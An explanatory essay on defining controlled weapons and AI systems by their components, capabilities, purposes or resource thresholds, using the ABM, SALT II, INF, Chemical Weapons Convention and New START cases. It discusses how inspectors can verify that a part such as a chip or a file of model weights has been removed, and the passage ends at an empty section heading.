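# Defining controlled AI systems by their components, and verifying that the components have been removed

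## What a definition of a controlled system has to do

A component-based definition covers a weapon, a machine or a computer system because it contains a named part, or a part above a stated specification. Arms control treaties, export regulations and proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) all use definitions of this kind. They also use definitions based on what a system can do, what its owner intends it for, or what went into making it. An advantage of defining a system by its parts is that an inspector can look for them. But an owner can take a part out before the inspection and put it back afterwards, or find another part that does the same job. How well such a definition works therefore depends on verification, which means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping its obligations.

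A limit means little unless both parties can agree on whether a particular object counts toward it. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia capped each side's strategic nuclear warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it never defined those warheads. Each government declared whatever number it wished to count and neither could check the other's figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress. Brookings' *New START and U.S. National Security* adds that the two sides may not have agreed on how to count. Both could have complied in good faith and still disagreed about whether the other had.

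The 1991 START treaty counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads observed on that type in flight tests, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. This gave both sides the same count, but the count was sometimes wrong. Gottemoeller (2020), a US negotiator of the successor treaty, New START, describes the results in *The New START Verification Regime*. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, though by some estimates it could have carried fourteen or more. American submarine missiles counted as eight each, though the navy had reduced some of them to four. New START dropped this rule and had inspectors count the objects on the front of selected missiles. It stayed in force until February 2026, though Russia suspended it in 2023 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

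### Four ways to write the same limit

Suppose a town wants to keep fast cars off its roads. It could ban any car with an engine larger than three litres. A police officer can apply this component-based definition by opening the bonnet and reading a plate. But it would ban a slow, heavy van with a large diesel engine and allow a fast, light car with a small turbocharged one.

The town could instead use a capability-based definition and ban any car with a measured top speed above 200 kilometres an hour. This directly measures what the town cares about, but the test needs a track, a driver, agreed weather and tyres, and an owner who has not limited the engine for the test. A purpose-based definition would ban cars meant for racing. Two identical cars might then be treated differently, and the constable would have to infer the owner's intention from a roll cage, a trailer and a race entry form.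 The last option is a resource threshold, which would ban any model that cost more than a certain sum to develop. The town could act early, because the accounts exist before anyone drives the car. But development cost is only loosely related to speed. A luxury saloon may be expensive to develop, and a workshop that copies a published design can build a very fast car for little money.

Real treaties use the same devices and often mix them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 defined the missiles it banned by capability. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) quotes the phrase "range capability of 500 km to 5,500 km". When Washington accused Moscow of breaking this rule with the 9M729 cruise missile, an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia let American experts inspect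 the missile, including the size of its fuel tanks. A large tank would give the experts reason to think the missile flies far, so a part can be evidence of a capability even when the rule defines the missile by the capability itself. Under a component-based rule, the tank alone would determine whether the missile was banned.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons except when their use is industrial, medical, protective or otherwise permitted, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). The drafters kept the wording broad so that it would cover poisons not yet invented. They then added three lists of named chemicals and stated that these lists do not define a chemical weapon. The lists give governments and inspectors specific chemicals to declare and look for, and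 the purpose clause covers toxic chemicals that the lists omit.

### The parts of an AI system

A chip is the piece of silicon that does a computer's arithmetic. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) describes three ways AI chips differ from the general-purpose processor, or CPU, of an ordinary computer. AI chips run many calculations at once, accept less precise numbers in exchange for speed, and often keep memory close to the processor.

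Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs on example data are good. The finished numbers are the weights. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so the same weights can be used to answer a question in one setting and operate a computer in another. In AI policy, the most common counterpart to the car's development budget is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

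A rule could name any of the components, such as chips, weights or the harness, but they differ greatly in how they can be inspected. A chip is a physical object with a location, while weights are a file that works just as well when copied. Training and inference can also take place years and continents apart, which affects where an inspector should look. Mittelsteadt points out that someone examining a drone wants to find the chips that run inference, because the training happened elsewhere and is over.

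### What verification is for

No inspection system catches every violation, so governments have had to decide how much detection is enough. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator and former Deputy Secretary of Defense. As Mittelsteadt quotes it, the aim is to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

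A test that requires detecting only "militarily significant" violations may miss small ones. When the US Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention, Defense Secretary William Perry said that inspectors would find large-scale production and stockpiling, but admitted that small illicit batches would be extremely difficult to detect. Some senators wanted high confidence of detection before ratifying. Senator Claiborne Pell, in the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), called that an impossible standard for weapons that people can make with simple equipment in small spaces, and defended the detect-and-respond test.

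The standard also requires that the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond be shorter than the time the violator needs to gain a useful advantage. Suppose a cheating state needs twenty-four months to build enough forbidden missiles to matter, inspectors visit every site once a year and recognise any violation they see, and the other side needs six months to respond. If the cheating begins the day after a visit, inspectors detect it within twelve months and the response is ready by month eighteen, so the treaty meets this part of the standard. Now suppose the owner can turn a permitted missile into a forbidden one over a weekend by bolting a part back on. The same inspectors may not detect the violation until about a year after the state has gained its advantage.

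The Congressional Research Service traces the detect-in-time test to the 1970s, before the work by Nitze with which it is associated. At that time, American officials called a treaty that met the test "adequately verifiable". The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard, which it called "effective verification". Its officials argued that the Soviet Union would also break rules where the breach brought no military gain, and that the United States would suffer politically if it failed to notice. In practice the two standards were much alike. Testifying for the INF Treaty in 1988, for example, Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed. He attributed this confidence to the clarity of the treaty's text as well as the inspections.

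A threshold in a definition has to be one that monitors can measure, however clearly it is written. SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty of 1979, forbade raising a missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can lift, by more than 5 per cent. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass thought it possible that the monitoring methods of the day could establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive monitors would have raised more false alarms, and a government that acts on a false alarm accuses a party that has kept its word. Even when a threshold can be measured, political leaders still have to judge whether a party has complied. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft 2014) distinguishes this judgment, which it calls verification, from monitoring, which gathers the information.

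Deterring cheating is a separate and weaker aim. Nitze's standard requires that the violation be detected, while deterrence requires only that a would-be violator fear detection. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate that under the Chemical Weapons Convention parties tempted to cheat "will never be sure they can evade detection", which is a much weaker claim than that they will be detected. Inspections also make cheating more expensive, since a state that wants to hide missiles may need new buildings for them. The state may also come to doubt the military value of weapons it has to hide. For these reasons, Mittelsteadt holds that a method that fails Nitze's test can still do some good.

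Deterrence, however, depends on the cheater's beliefs and appetite for risk. A government that wants the weapon badly enough, or correctly judges the inspectors to be weak, will go ahead, and its rival will get no warning. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) published an argument that poor verification can be worse than none because it offers false comfort, discourages other ways of reducing the threat, and gives the other side a reason to cheat. Whether poor verification helps or harms in a given case depends largely on whether the inspected party knows how little the inspectors can see. It will probably find out over a treaty lasting ten or fifteen years with regular inspections.

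### Four questions to ask of a part

A component makes a better basis for a rule if it is necessary for the capability, an inspector can see it, nothing else can replace it, and it is hard to put back.

A part is necessary if removing it from the machine as it stands also removes the function. A car needs its engine to move, but not its racing stripes. If a rule names an unnecessary part, owners can comply by removing it and still have the function.

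Whether inspectors can see a component depends on what its owner wants to keep secret and what equipment the inspectors have, as much as on the component itself. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of the relevant range whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads because, Gottemoeller explains, both governments thought it too sensitive to let foreigners close enough to tell the difference. Under New START, the two sides agreed on ways to inspect warheads, although the warheads themselves had become no easier to see. The host put a soft cover over the objects on a missile's front end so that inspectors could count them without learning their design, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was. AI software is harder to inspect because it leaves no outward mark when it runs and states guard the code closely. Mittelsteadt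 therefore proposes opening only selected subsystems of a weapon, which he calls verification zones.

Replacement differs from necessity because it concerns the machines that an owner could build once the rule exists. A car on the road today may need its big engine, but next year's model may reach the same speed with an electric motor. AI chips have the same weakness, because a CPU can also run AI algorithms. It is usually slower, but it may be fast enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt expected large autonomous vehicles to need the specialised chips because they must react in real time, and he suggested that regulators need not worry about systems too slow to be dangerous. He also warned that better CPUs or more efficient AI methods could change this. Since the answer to the replacement question can change over time, a rule that relies on it needs a way to be revised.

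The last question, reversibility, is how quickly, cheaply and secretly the owner can restore the part. Restoration time is one of the lengths of time Nitze compares. Replacing a cut-up missile takes a factory, but software can change as soon as the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt therefore concludes that inspections alone "only offer certainty in the very short term".

### Absent, unable, and still unable later

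People who say that a component "is gone" may mean that the part is absent now, that the system cannot perform the component's function, or that the system will remain unable to perform it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A system can lack the part and still perform the function, and a system that cannot perform the function now may be able to later.

An inspector can show that a part is absent by looking, provided the part is visible and the inspector has looked everywhere it could be. Showing that a system is unable to do something requires either testing it or showing that the missing part was necessary and that nothing else on board can do its work. A drone with no AI chip in its weapons circuit may still fire on the orders of an AI program running in another subsystem or on the ground. Mittelsteadt's hardware inspection therefore requires two findings, that the subsystem contains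 no AI chip and that it is provably cut off from any AI outside it. The START negotiators also saw this problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that some START inspections existed to confirm that items removed from the treaty's database were truly incapable of strategic missions. New START continued to provide for inspections of converted weapons.

Claims about the future depend on different facts, such as where the removed part is now, who holds spares, how long refitting takes, and whether anyone will check. Mittelsteadt uses the term "sustained verification" for methods that show whether a system has changed since it passed inspection. The system's inability to perform the function does not have to be permanent. By Nitze's standard, restoring the function only has to take longer than noticing the attempt and responding to it, so slow refitting and frequent checking can partly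 substitute for each other.

A developer who deletes a file of weights in front of an inspector has shown only that the file is no longer on that disk. The computer can still do everything it did before if a similar model is on another disk, and the developer can quickly restore the original by transferring a copy kept in another building.

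## Arms treaties that define weapons by parts, by performance and by purpose

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles, and it named the parts of those defences. At the time, a radar found and tracked the incoming warhead, and a launcher fired an interceptor missile at it. Many officials believed that neither government would cut its missiles while the other was building a widespread defence against them, so the two sides agreed to keep defences small. Each could defend its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one.

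### Parts defined by role and by test

Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system by its function, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or parts of them in flight. It then lists interceptor missiles, launchers and radars as what such systems were "currently consisting of". The United States and the Soviet Union also had missiles, launchers and radars for shooting down aircraft, so the treaty had to specify which ones counted. An interceptor counted if it was built and deployed for an ABM role, or if it belonged to a type "tested in an ABM mode". The same two conditions applied to radars. A launcher counted if it was built and deployed to fire ABM interceptors.

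The treaty identified its components partly by their purpose and partly by how they had been tested. The testing condition was easier to check. In April 1972 the American delegation explained how it read that condition, in a statement printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A missile would count if its owner flew it against a target that followed the path of a strategic ballistic missile, or flew it higher than any defence against aircraft would need. A radar would count if it took measurements on such a target during re-entry. Because the treaty refers to a "type", one such test would bring every missile or radar of the same type under the limits.

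Neither side had inspectors in the other's country. The treaty relied on national technical means, a state's own monitoring from outside, and forbade deliberate concealment. Flight tests suited this arrangement because they happen in the open and the missile radios measurements back to its engineers. Krass noted in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book, that these signals, called telemetry, could help show whether an anti-aircraft missile was being tested in an ABM mode. The signals also revealed how good the owner's air defences were, which no treaty covered, so a government could have an ordinary military reason to encrypt them. The Soviet Union began doing so in the mid-1970s. The later SALT II treaty forbade encryption only where it impeded verification, a distinction Krass considered poorly defined.

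The treaty also counted components, such as launchers, that were under construction, under repair or mothballed, so a party could not escape the limit by leaving them switched off. Article VI forbade the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, because negotiators worried that improved air-defence missiles might one day be able to do so. This clause is based on capability but sets no numerical threshold. The parties had not agreed how much capability was too much, and they had to return to the question in the 1990s.

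### What power times antenna area measures

Large phased-array radars posed a special difficulty. They steer their beams electronically instead of turning their antennas, which makes them useful for following many fast objects at once. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that one above a certain size would have an "inherent capacity for ABM use", even if it was built for air defence or air traffic control. A country with many such radars would already have part of a nationwide missile defence, and could add the interceptors later.

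The parties needed a number that measured this capacity without asking what the radar was for. They chose the product of the radar's mean emitted power in watts and its antenna area in square metres, and called it the radar's "potential". The reason for multiplying these two quantities follows from some simple physics. Suppose a radar with mean power P must search a patch of sky of angular size Ω in a time T. It sends out energy PT. At a distance R the patch covers an area ΩR², so each square metre there receives PT/(ΩR²). A warhead that reflects like an object of area σ sends back σ times that amount, and the echo spreads over a sphere of area 4πR². An antenna of area A then collects, ignoring losses,

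E = P × A × T × σ / (4π × Ω × R⁴).

For a given search task and a given warhead, the builder can increase the returning energy only by increasing P or A, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. A radar with 100 kilowatts and 30 square metres has a potential of three million watt-square metres, and so does one with 30 kilowatts and 100 square metres. Because the potential needed rises with the fourth power of R, doubling the potential extends the search distance by only about 19 per cent, and doubling the distance takes sixteen times the potential. Radars just above and just below a limit therefore perform almost identically.

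The two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million watt-square-metres, except for early-warning radars and radars within the permitted deployment areas and test ranges. The figure came from the agreed value for the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of two large radars that the United States was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Under the agreed statement, this radar's potential "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million", so both governments could use the number without settling the radar's exact output.

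Potential measures a radar's searching power, but a missile defence also depends on how precisely the radar can follow one warhead, how fast its computers are, and whether it is connected to an interceptor. A satellite photograph can show the size of the antenna, but an observer has to estimate the mean power by other means, such as from the radar's transmissions.

The parties also exempted radars for tracking objects in space and radars used as national technical means of verification. A radar of ten million watt-square-metres was therefore lawful for following satellites but not for directing air defences, so the rule depended partly on purpose, which it had otherwise avoided. The negotiators regulated early-warning radars by location and direction, both of which are easy to check from a satellite. New ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect an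 incoming attack but would contribute little to defending the interior.

### Parts that did not exist in 1972

The word "currently" in Article II shows that the drafters expected the list of components to go out of date. They added an agreed statement for systems "based on other physical principles", such as a beam weapon that needed no interceptor. If a future system included components "capable of substituting" for interceptors, launchers or radars, the parties would discuss specific limits on that system and amend the treaty.

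The Department of State read the treaty strictly in 1972. Because Article II defined an ABM system by its function, and Article III permitted only systems made of interceptors, launchers and radars, nobody could deploy any other kind until the parties amended the treaty. A new device could be added to a permitted system only if it could not replace one of the three listed parts. Anyone applying this reading to an actual sensor or laser would have to judge its capability, specifically whether it could do the work of a radar or an interceptor.

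The question became urgent in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included space-based weapons. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems and components. Some Americans argued that the ban covered only the technologies of 1972, because Article II listed only those, and that the United States could therefore develop and test space-based lasers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986), such a reading would have allowed extensive testing of SDI weapons if the American government had adopted it.

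Soviet negotiators wanted to restrict SDI, but they conceded that the 1972 ABM Treaty defined only the components that existed when it was signed. They added that it was hard to tell which part of a space-based system replaced the radar and which replaced the interceptor. A satellite that finds a missile, then aims and fires a beam at it, performs the functions of several 1972 components. In 1986 they proposed defining a component as any space-based device that could form part of an ABM system and could track strategic missiles, guide weapons toward them or destroy them.

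This wording would have covered devices not yet invented, but it gave monitors less to look for than a list of named parts. To address this, the Soviet side proposed that the ban begin at a visible step in a weapon's development, when engineers built a mockup or test model. Each side would open its laboratories so that the other could check that none existed. CIA analysts noted that Soviet engineers built mockups only after the government had approved a weapon for full development, whereas American engineers often built them before anyone had chosen a design. The rule would therefore have stopped American work sooner. The Soviet negotiators described their definitions as guidelines for discussion.

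### The speed limits of 1997

A different gap in the treaty began to matter in 1991, when Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defences against such missiles, known as theatre missile defences. The treaty did not limit these defences, but Article VI forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, and no text defined where that ability began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States wanted assurance that its new systems were lawful even if they had some theoretical ability against strategic missiles. Russia feared that the United States would use those systems against Russian missiles.

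In September 1997 the parties signed two agreements that replaced the vague standard of ability with measurable speeds. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a non-ABM interceptor complied with Article VI if, in its tests, it flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and the target missile flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. The two limits on the target are nearly equivalent, since a ballistic missile needs a speed of roughly 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. A missile that travels 10,000 kilometres needs about 7 kilometres per second, so tests against only the slower targets do not show that a defence can hit the faster ones.

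The limits applied to what a system had done in tests. *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), a fact sheet on the agreement, classed slower systems by the "maximum demonstrated velocities" of their interceptors. One advantage was that other governments could observe a test. But an interceptor that had never exceeded 3 kilometres per second might be able to go faster, and a system that had succeeded against slow targets might also work against faster ones.

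Faster interceptors worried Russia most, but the rule for them was looser. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) kept the limits on targets and banned space-based interceptors, along with any space-based substitute for them. It set no top speed for interceptors on land, at sea or in the air, and left each country to decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty.

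The agreements never took effect, so their speed limits were never tested in a dispute over a real system. They depended on a separate memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors as parties to the treaty, and the Clinton administration did not submit that memorandum to the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States then withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, as recorded in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

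### Differences that a satellite can see

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited offensive weapons. It capped each side's combined total of ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles at 2,400, falling to 2,250. The United States never ratified the treaty, so its definitions are more useful as examples of drafting than as evidence of how such rules work in practice.

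The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) defined heavy bombers partly by name, listing the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types. Future types would count if they could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to the named aircraft. Types equipped for cruise or ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres also counted.

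The treaty counted every aircraft of a listed type as a bomber, but air forces also use bomber airframes as tankers and patrol aircraft. It exempted these aircraft only if they had "functionally related observable differences" showing that they could not perform the mission of a heavy bomber. The differences had to be verifiable by national technical means, with cooperative measures where necessary.

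This phrase requires a difference to be visible and to affect what the aircraft can do. Suppose an air force turns a bomber into a tanker. If it only paints the aircraft white, a satellite can see the paint, but the aircraft can drop bombs as well as before. If it instead removes the bomb-aiming computer, the aircraft becomes a weaker bomber, but a satellite can't see the change. Replacing the bomb bay with a fixed fuel tank and closing the fuselage where the doors used to be might meet both requirements, because an observer who sees the closed fuselage has reason to believe that the aircraft can't drop bombs.

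A weaker rule applied to bombers that counted under the treaty in any case. A separate ceiling of 1,320 covered the combined total of missiles with several independently aimed warheads and bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. A B-52 without such cruise missiles stayed outside that ceiling if it had "externally observable differences" from a B-52 with them. These differences did not have to relate to function. They served as a label, and the other side had to trust that the owner had labeled the right aircraft.

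The parties could waive the stricter rule, and the visible proof it required, when they agreed on how to classify an aircraft. The Soviet Union committed to giving its 31 Myasishchev tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. But the parties required no such differences for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft. They agreed to treat it, in its configuration at the time, as a different type from the Tupolev-95, and added that this set no precedent.

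The definition also set no limit on how easily a conversion could be reversed. An observer could tell from a closed bomb bay that the aircraft was not a bomber that day, but not how many weeks a workshop would need to reopen it. New START's conversion rules later addressed this more directly.

The parties did limit the parts of one missile. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the RS-14, a light ICBM that the United States called the SS-16. It also agreed not to produce the missile's third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for targeting that vehicle. The list omits the first two stages, so a two-stage missile with a shorter range would have remained lawful. The ban on the upper parts was presumably meant to stop anyone from turning that missile into an ICBM.

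SALT II covered future technology more directly than the ABM Treaty did. It described independently targetable warheads in terms of the equipment then in use, such as a dispensing mechanism with computers and small engines, and added warheads aimed separately by "other devices which may be developed in the future". A new device would fall under the rule without fresh negotiations. The drafters could do this because the function was narrow. An observer may be able to recognise in a flight test that a missile is sending two warheads to unrelated aim points, whatever device it uses.

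### The range of the Backfire bomber

Which future types counted as heavy bombers was disputed from 1974 to 1979 because of the Tu-22M, a twin-engined, supersonic Soviet aircraft that NATO called Backfire. Colonel Stephen Croker of the US Air Force traced the argument through the American bureaucracy in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980), written for a State Department seminar. He found that it had begun as a military problem and become a political one.

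The Soviet Union maintained that Backfire was a medium bomber for use in Europe, in Asia and at sea. Early on, American analysts estimated its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, or about 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres, but the first version fell short of that. By 1975 the American agencies agreed that the aircraft had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling. Later studies concluded that it could do so by flying one way at high altitude and landing in another country. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a substantially longer range than the CIA did.

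The agencies were partly arguing over what "range" meant. An aircraft may be able to reach a target but not return, and it flies less far at low altitude. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper critical of American policy, pointed out that range also depends on the payload and the place of launch, and that refuelling in the air can quickly turn a shorter-range bomber into an intercontinental one. Backfire had a refuelling probe, and the US Defense Department judged that Soviet engineers could also extend its range fairly easily by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in the weapons bay.

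The agencies were using different definitions, so better measurements would not have ended their disagreement. Croker records that they agreed on much of the technical assessment and on the fact that the Soviet Union was assigning Backfire in nearly equal numbers to its long-range and naval air forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff applied a capability-based definition and wanted to count the aircraft because it could reach the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency applied a purpose-based definition and wanted to leave it out because the Soviet Union had designed and deployed it mainly for other missions. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense described it as "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber", a fair summary of why no dividing line between the two classes suited it.

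A broad definition would also have affected American forces. The Soviet Union had argued since 1969 that any weapon able to strike the other side's homeland was strategic, wherever it was based, which would have included American aircraft in Europe. If the United States had insisted on counting Backfire for what it could do on an unusual mission, the Soviets would have demanded the same for those aircraft. Several American agencies wanted to avoid this more than they wanted to count Backfire. By May 1975 the argument within the American delegation had become so bitter that its chairman, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his team to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

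The final text left the matter open. It did not list Backfire, and it left a joint commission to agree on the criteria for judging future bombers. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Leonid Brezhnev instead read out a statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the aircraft an intercontinental capability or increase its radius by refuelling in flight. He also promised to keep production at the present rate. When President Carter asked him to confirm that this meant thirty a year, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer. Brezhnev confirmed the figure only after further argument the next day.

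American senators noticed that the statement conflicted with the facts, because Backfire already had some intercontinental capability and had carried a refuelling probe since the first production version. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that the United States could probably detect any large-scale effort to extend the aircraft's range or payload, but a House panel thought that significant improvements could escape detection by national technical means. The promise about production was easier to check, because analysts can count aircraft, but Senator Carl Levin wondered whether a thirty-first or thirty-second aircraft in a year would justify abandoning the treaty. After five years of argument about performance, the clearest limit on Backfire was a production rate, which did not depend on the definition of a heavy bomber.

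### Range in the INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty defined weapons by performance, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. SALT II's text on cruise missiles shows how detailed such a definition has to be. It defined range as the greatest distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode until its fuel ran out, measured over the ground from launch to impact. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as longer-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt from the limit only if its external design distinguished it from the longer-range types.

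Range limits work best when the owner tests the missile to its full range. If no such test has taken place, or if the other side missed it, the range has to be estimated from the missile's engineering. This was the difficulty with Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which the United States said exceeded the lower range limit of the INF Treaty. A proposal to let American experts examine its fuel tanks would have given them one important fact, but not enough to establish the missile's range.

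Suppose a missile holds 290 kilograms of fuel and burns 0.6 kilograms per kilometre. It flies about 480 kilometres and is lawful. With a better engine that burns 0.5 kilograms per kilometre, the same missile flies 580 kilometres and is banned. The body and the tank have not changed, so experts who viewed the missile on display could not tell the two versions apart. To determine its range, they would also need data on the engine, the payload and the way the missile flies, or a test flight they could trust. The owner may have good military reasons to keep all of that secret.

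A performance definition can still make verification easier if it leaves out a feature that is harder to observe. The INF ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles. During the SALT II negotiations in November 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, pointed out that the Soviet Backfire bomber might carry cruise missiles that Moscow called conventional, and that the United States would have little confidence that they were. Carter then dropped his opposition to including American conventional cruise missiles in the SALT II ban. Both agreements limited more weapons than the negotiators were chiefly worried about so that neither would depend on a judgment about warheads.

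### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate lists of chemicals, but it also needed a purpose test because the same toxic chemical can be used lawfully in industry and unlawfully in war. A ban on every toxic chemical would have stopped ordinary manufacturing.

The chemical convention keeps its lists separate from its definition, so a state cannot defend a poison by pointing out that it is not on the lists. Article II of the ABM Treaty instead puts its description of function and its list of parts in one sentence, joined by "currently consisting of", so lawyers could later argue over whether the list limited the function.

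This breadth makes verification harder. An inspector can identify a chemical in a sample and compare it with a declaration, but can't tell from the sample why the owner made it. Quantity, storage and equipment may make one explanation more likely than another, though they are more helpful for judging a large stockpile than a small illicit batch. A purpose-based definition can therefore cover a weapon completely even if inspectors have a realistic chance of finding only part of what it covers.

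| Treaty | What the text defined | What the other side could observe | How the parties contested it | How it aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | A function, with three current components identified by role or by testing, and a limit on radar power times antenna area | Launchers, antennas, radar locations and flight tests; radar power only by estimate | Whether space-based weapons fell under the 1972 list, and where theatre defences became strategic ones | New technology blurred the list within about a decade; the speed limits of 1997 never took effect |
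| SALT II, 1979 | Bombers by named type, future bombers by mission, with exemptions for visible differences related to function | Airframes, external changes and numbers of aircraft | Whether Backfire's marginal range made it a heavy bomber | The treaty left criteria for new bombers to later talks, and the United States never ratified it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles by range | Test flights and external size; fuel tanks and engines only if the owner allowed it | Whether the Russian 9M729 flew farther than the permitted range | The range limits could cover new designs, but each design needed its own estimate |
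| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals by purpose, with separate lists for declaration and inspection | Declared chemicals, plants and large stockpiles; purpose only by inference | Whether inspectors' difficulty in finding small batches made the ban too weak to ratify | The purpose test covers new poisons, while the lists name only known ones |

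## Treaty cases in which parts were removed and inspectors checked

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each government to stop counting a missile launcher or bomber toward the treaty's limits without destroying it. The owner removed certain parts, and the other side's inspectors could check the work. The United States converted 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 bombers this way. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the work had made the tubes and bombers incapable of nuclear use, and the two governments had not settled the matter when the treaty expired in February 2026.

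New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American commentary for the Senate, explains that the limit of 800 was meant to prevent a "break out", in which one side quickly fills a stock of empty launchers. Empty missile tubes therefore still counted, and if the US Navy wanted to keep a submarine in service and stop counting some of its tubes, it had to convert them.

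### What the Protocol required

The Protocol, the long technical part of the treaty, distinguished conversion from elimination. To eliminate a bomber, the owner cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, and left the pieces in the open for 60 days so that satellites could photograph them. The cut could not be at an assembly joint, presumably because a mechanic could reattach parts separated there. If the owner of a solid-fuel missile burned out the fuel of the first stage, it then had to cut the empty casing in half or make a hole in it at least a metre wide.

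A conversion could leave a launcher or bomber whole but had to make it "incapable of employing" the missiles or nuclear weapons in question, and the other party had to be able to confirm the result. Neither condition specified how long the incapacity had to last or how much work reversing it should take.

Under the Protocol, the owner of a submarine tube could reduce the tube's height or diameter until it no longer held the owner's smallest submarine missile, remove critical components of the launcher, or devise its own procedure. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, discussed these procedures with readers in 2018 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The rules for bombers offered similar options, including altering the external attachments for pylons, the structures that hold weapons under a wing.

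An owner who devised a new procedure had to notify the other side. If the other side asked, the owner also had to discuss and demonstrate the procedure in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments handled questions about the treaty. But according to the American commentary, the owner "would not be obligated to delay the use of the new procedures" until the other side agreed.

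A government had to hold one on-site exhibition for each type of item, after converting the first one, whichever procedure it had used. Visitors saw the changes and recorded the features that distinguished a converted item from an unconverted one, so that later inspectors would know what to look for. After each conversion, a submarine had to be available for inspection at its base for 30 days, and a bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for the same period.

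SALT II required "functionally related observable differences" that satellites could verify. New START also accepted differences visible only during an inspection, so a country could convert a bomber by changing parts inside it. The other side could check those parts only while its inspectors were able to visit.

Those inspectors could go to submarine bases but not to shipyards, because neither government could have adequately protected its sensitive equipment there. The parties relied on satellites to follow submarines in the yards, but satellites could show only that a submarine was in dock, not whether workers were reinstalling a part at the bottom of a missile tube. Inspectors would have had to check for that after the submarine returned to base.

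The drafters had deliberately made the rules lighter than those of the 1991 START treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the provisions for converting and eliminating weapons as "far less demanding" than START's. According to Podvig, the treaty lacked more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START. If so, the flexibility Russia objected to in 2018 was partly a result of its own wish to save money.

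### Fifty-six tubes and forty-one bombers

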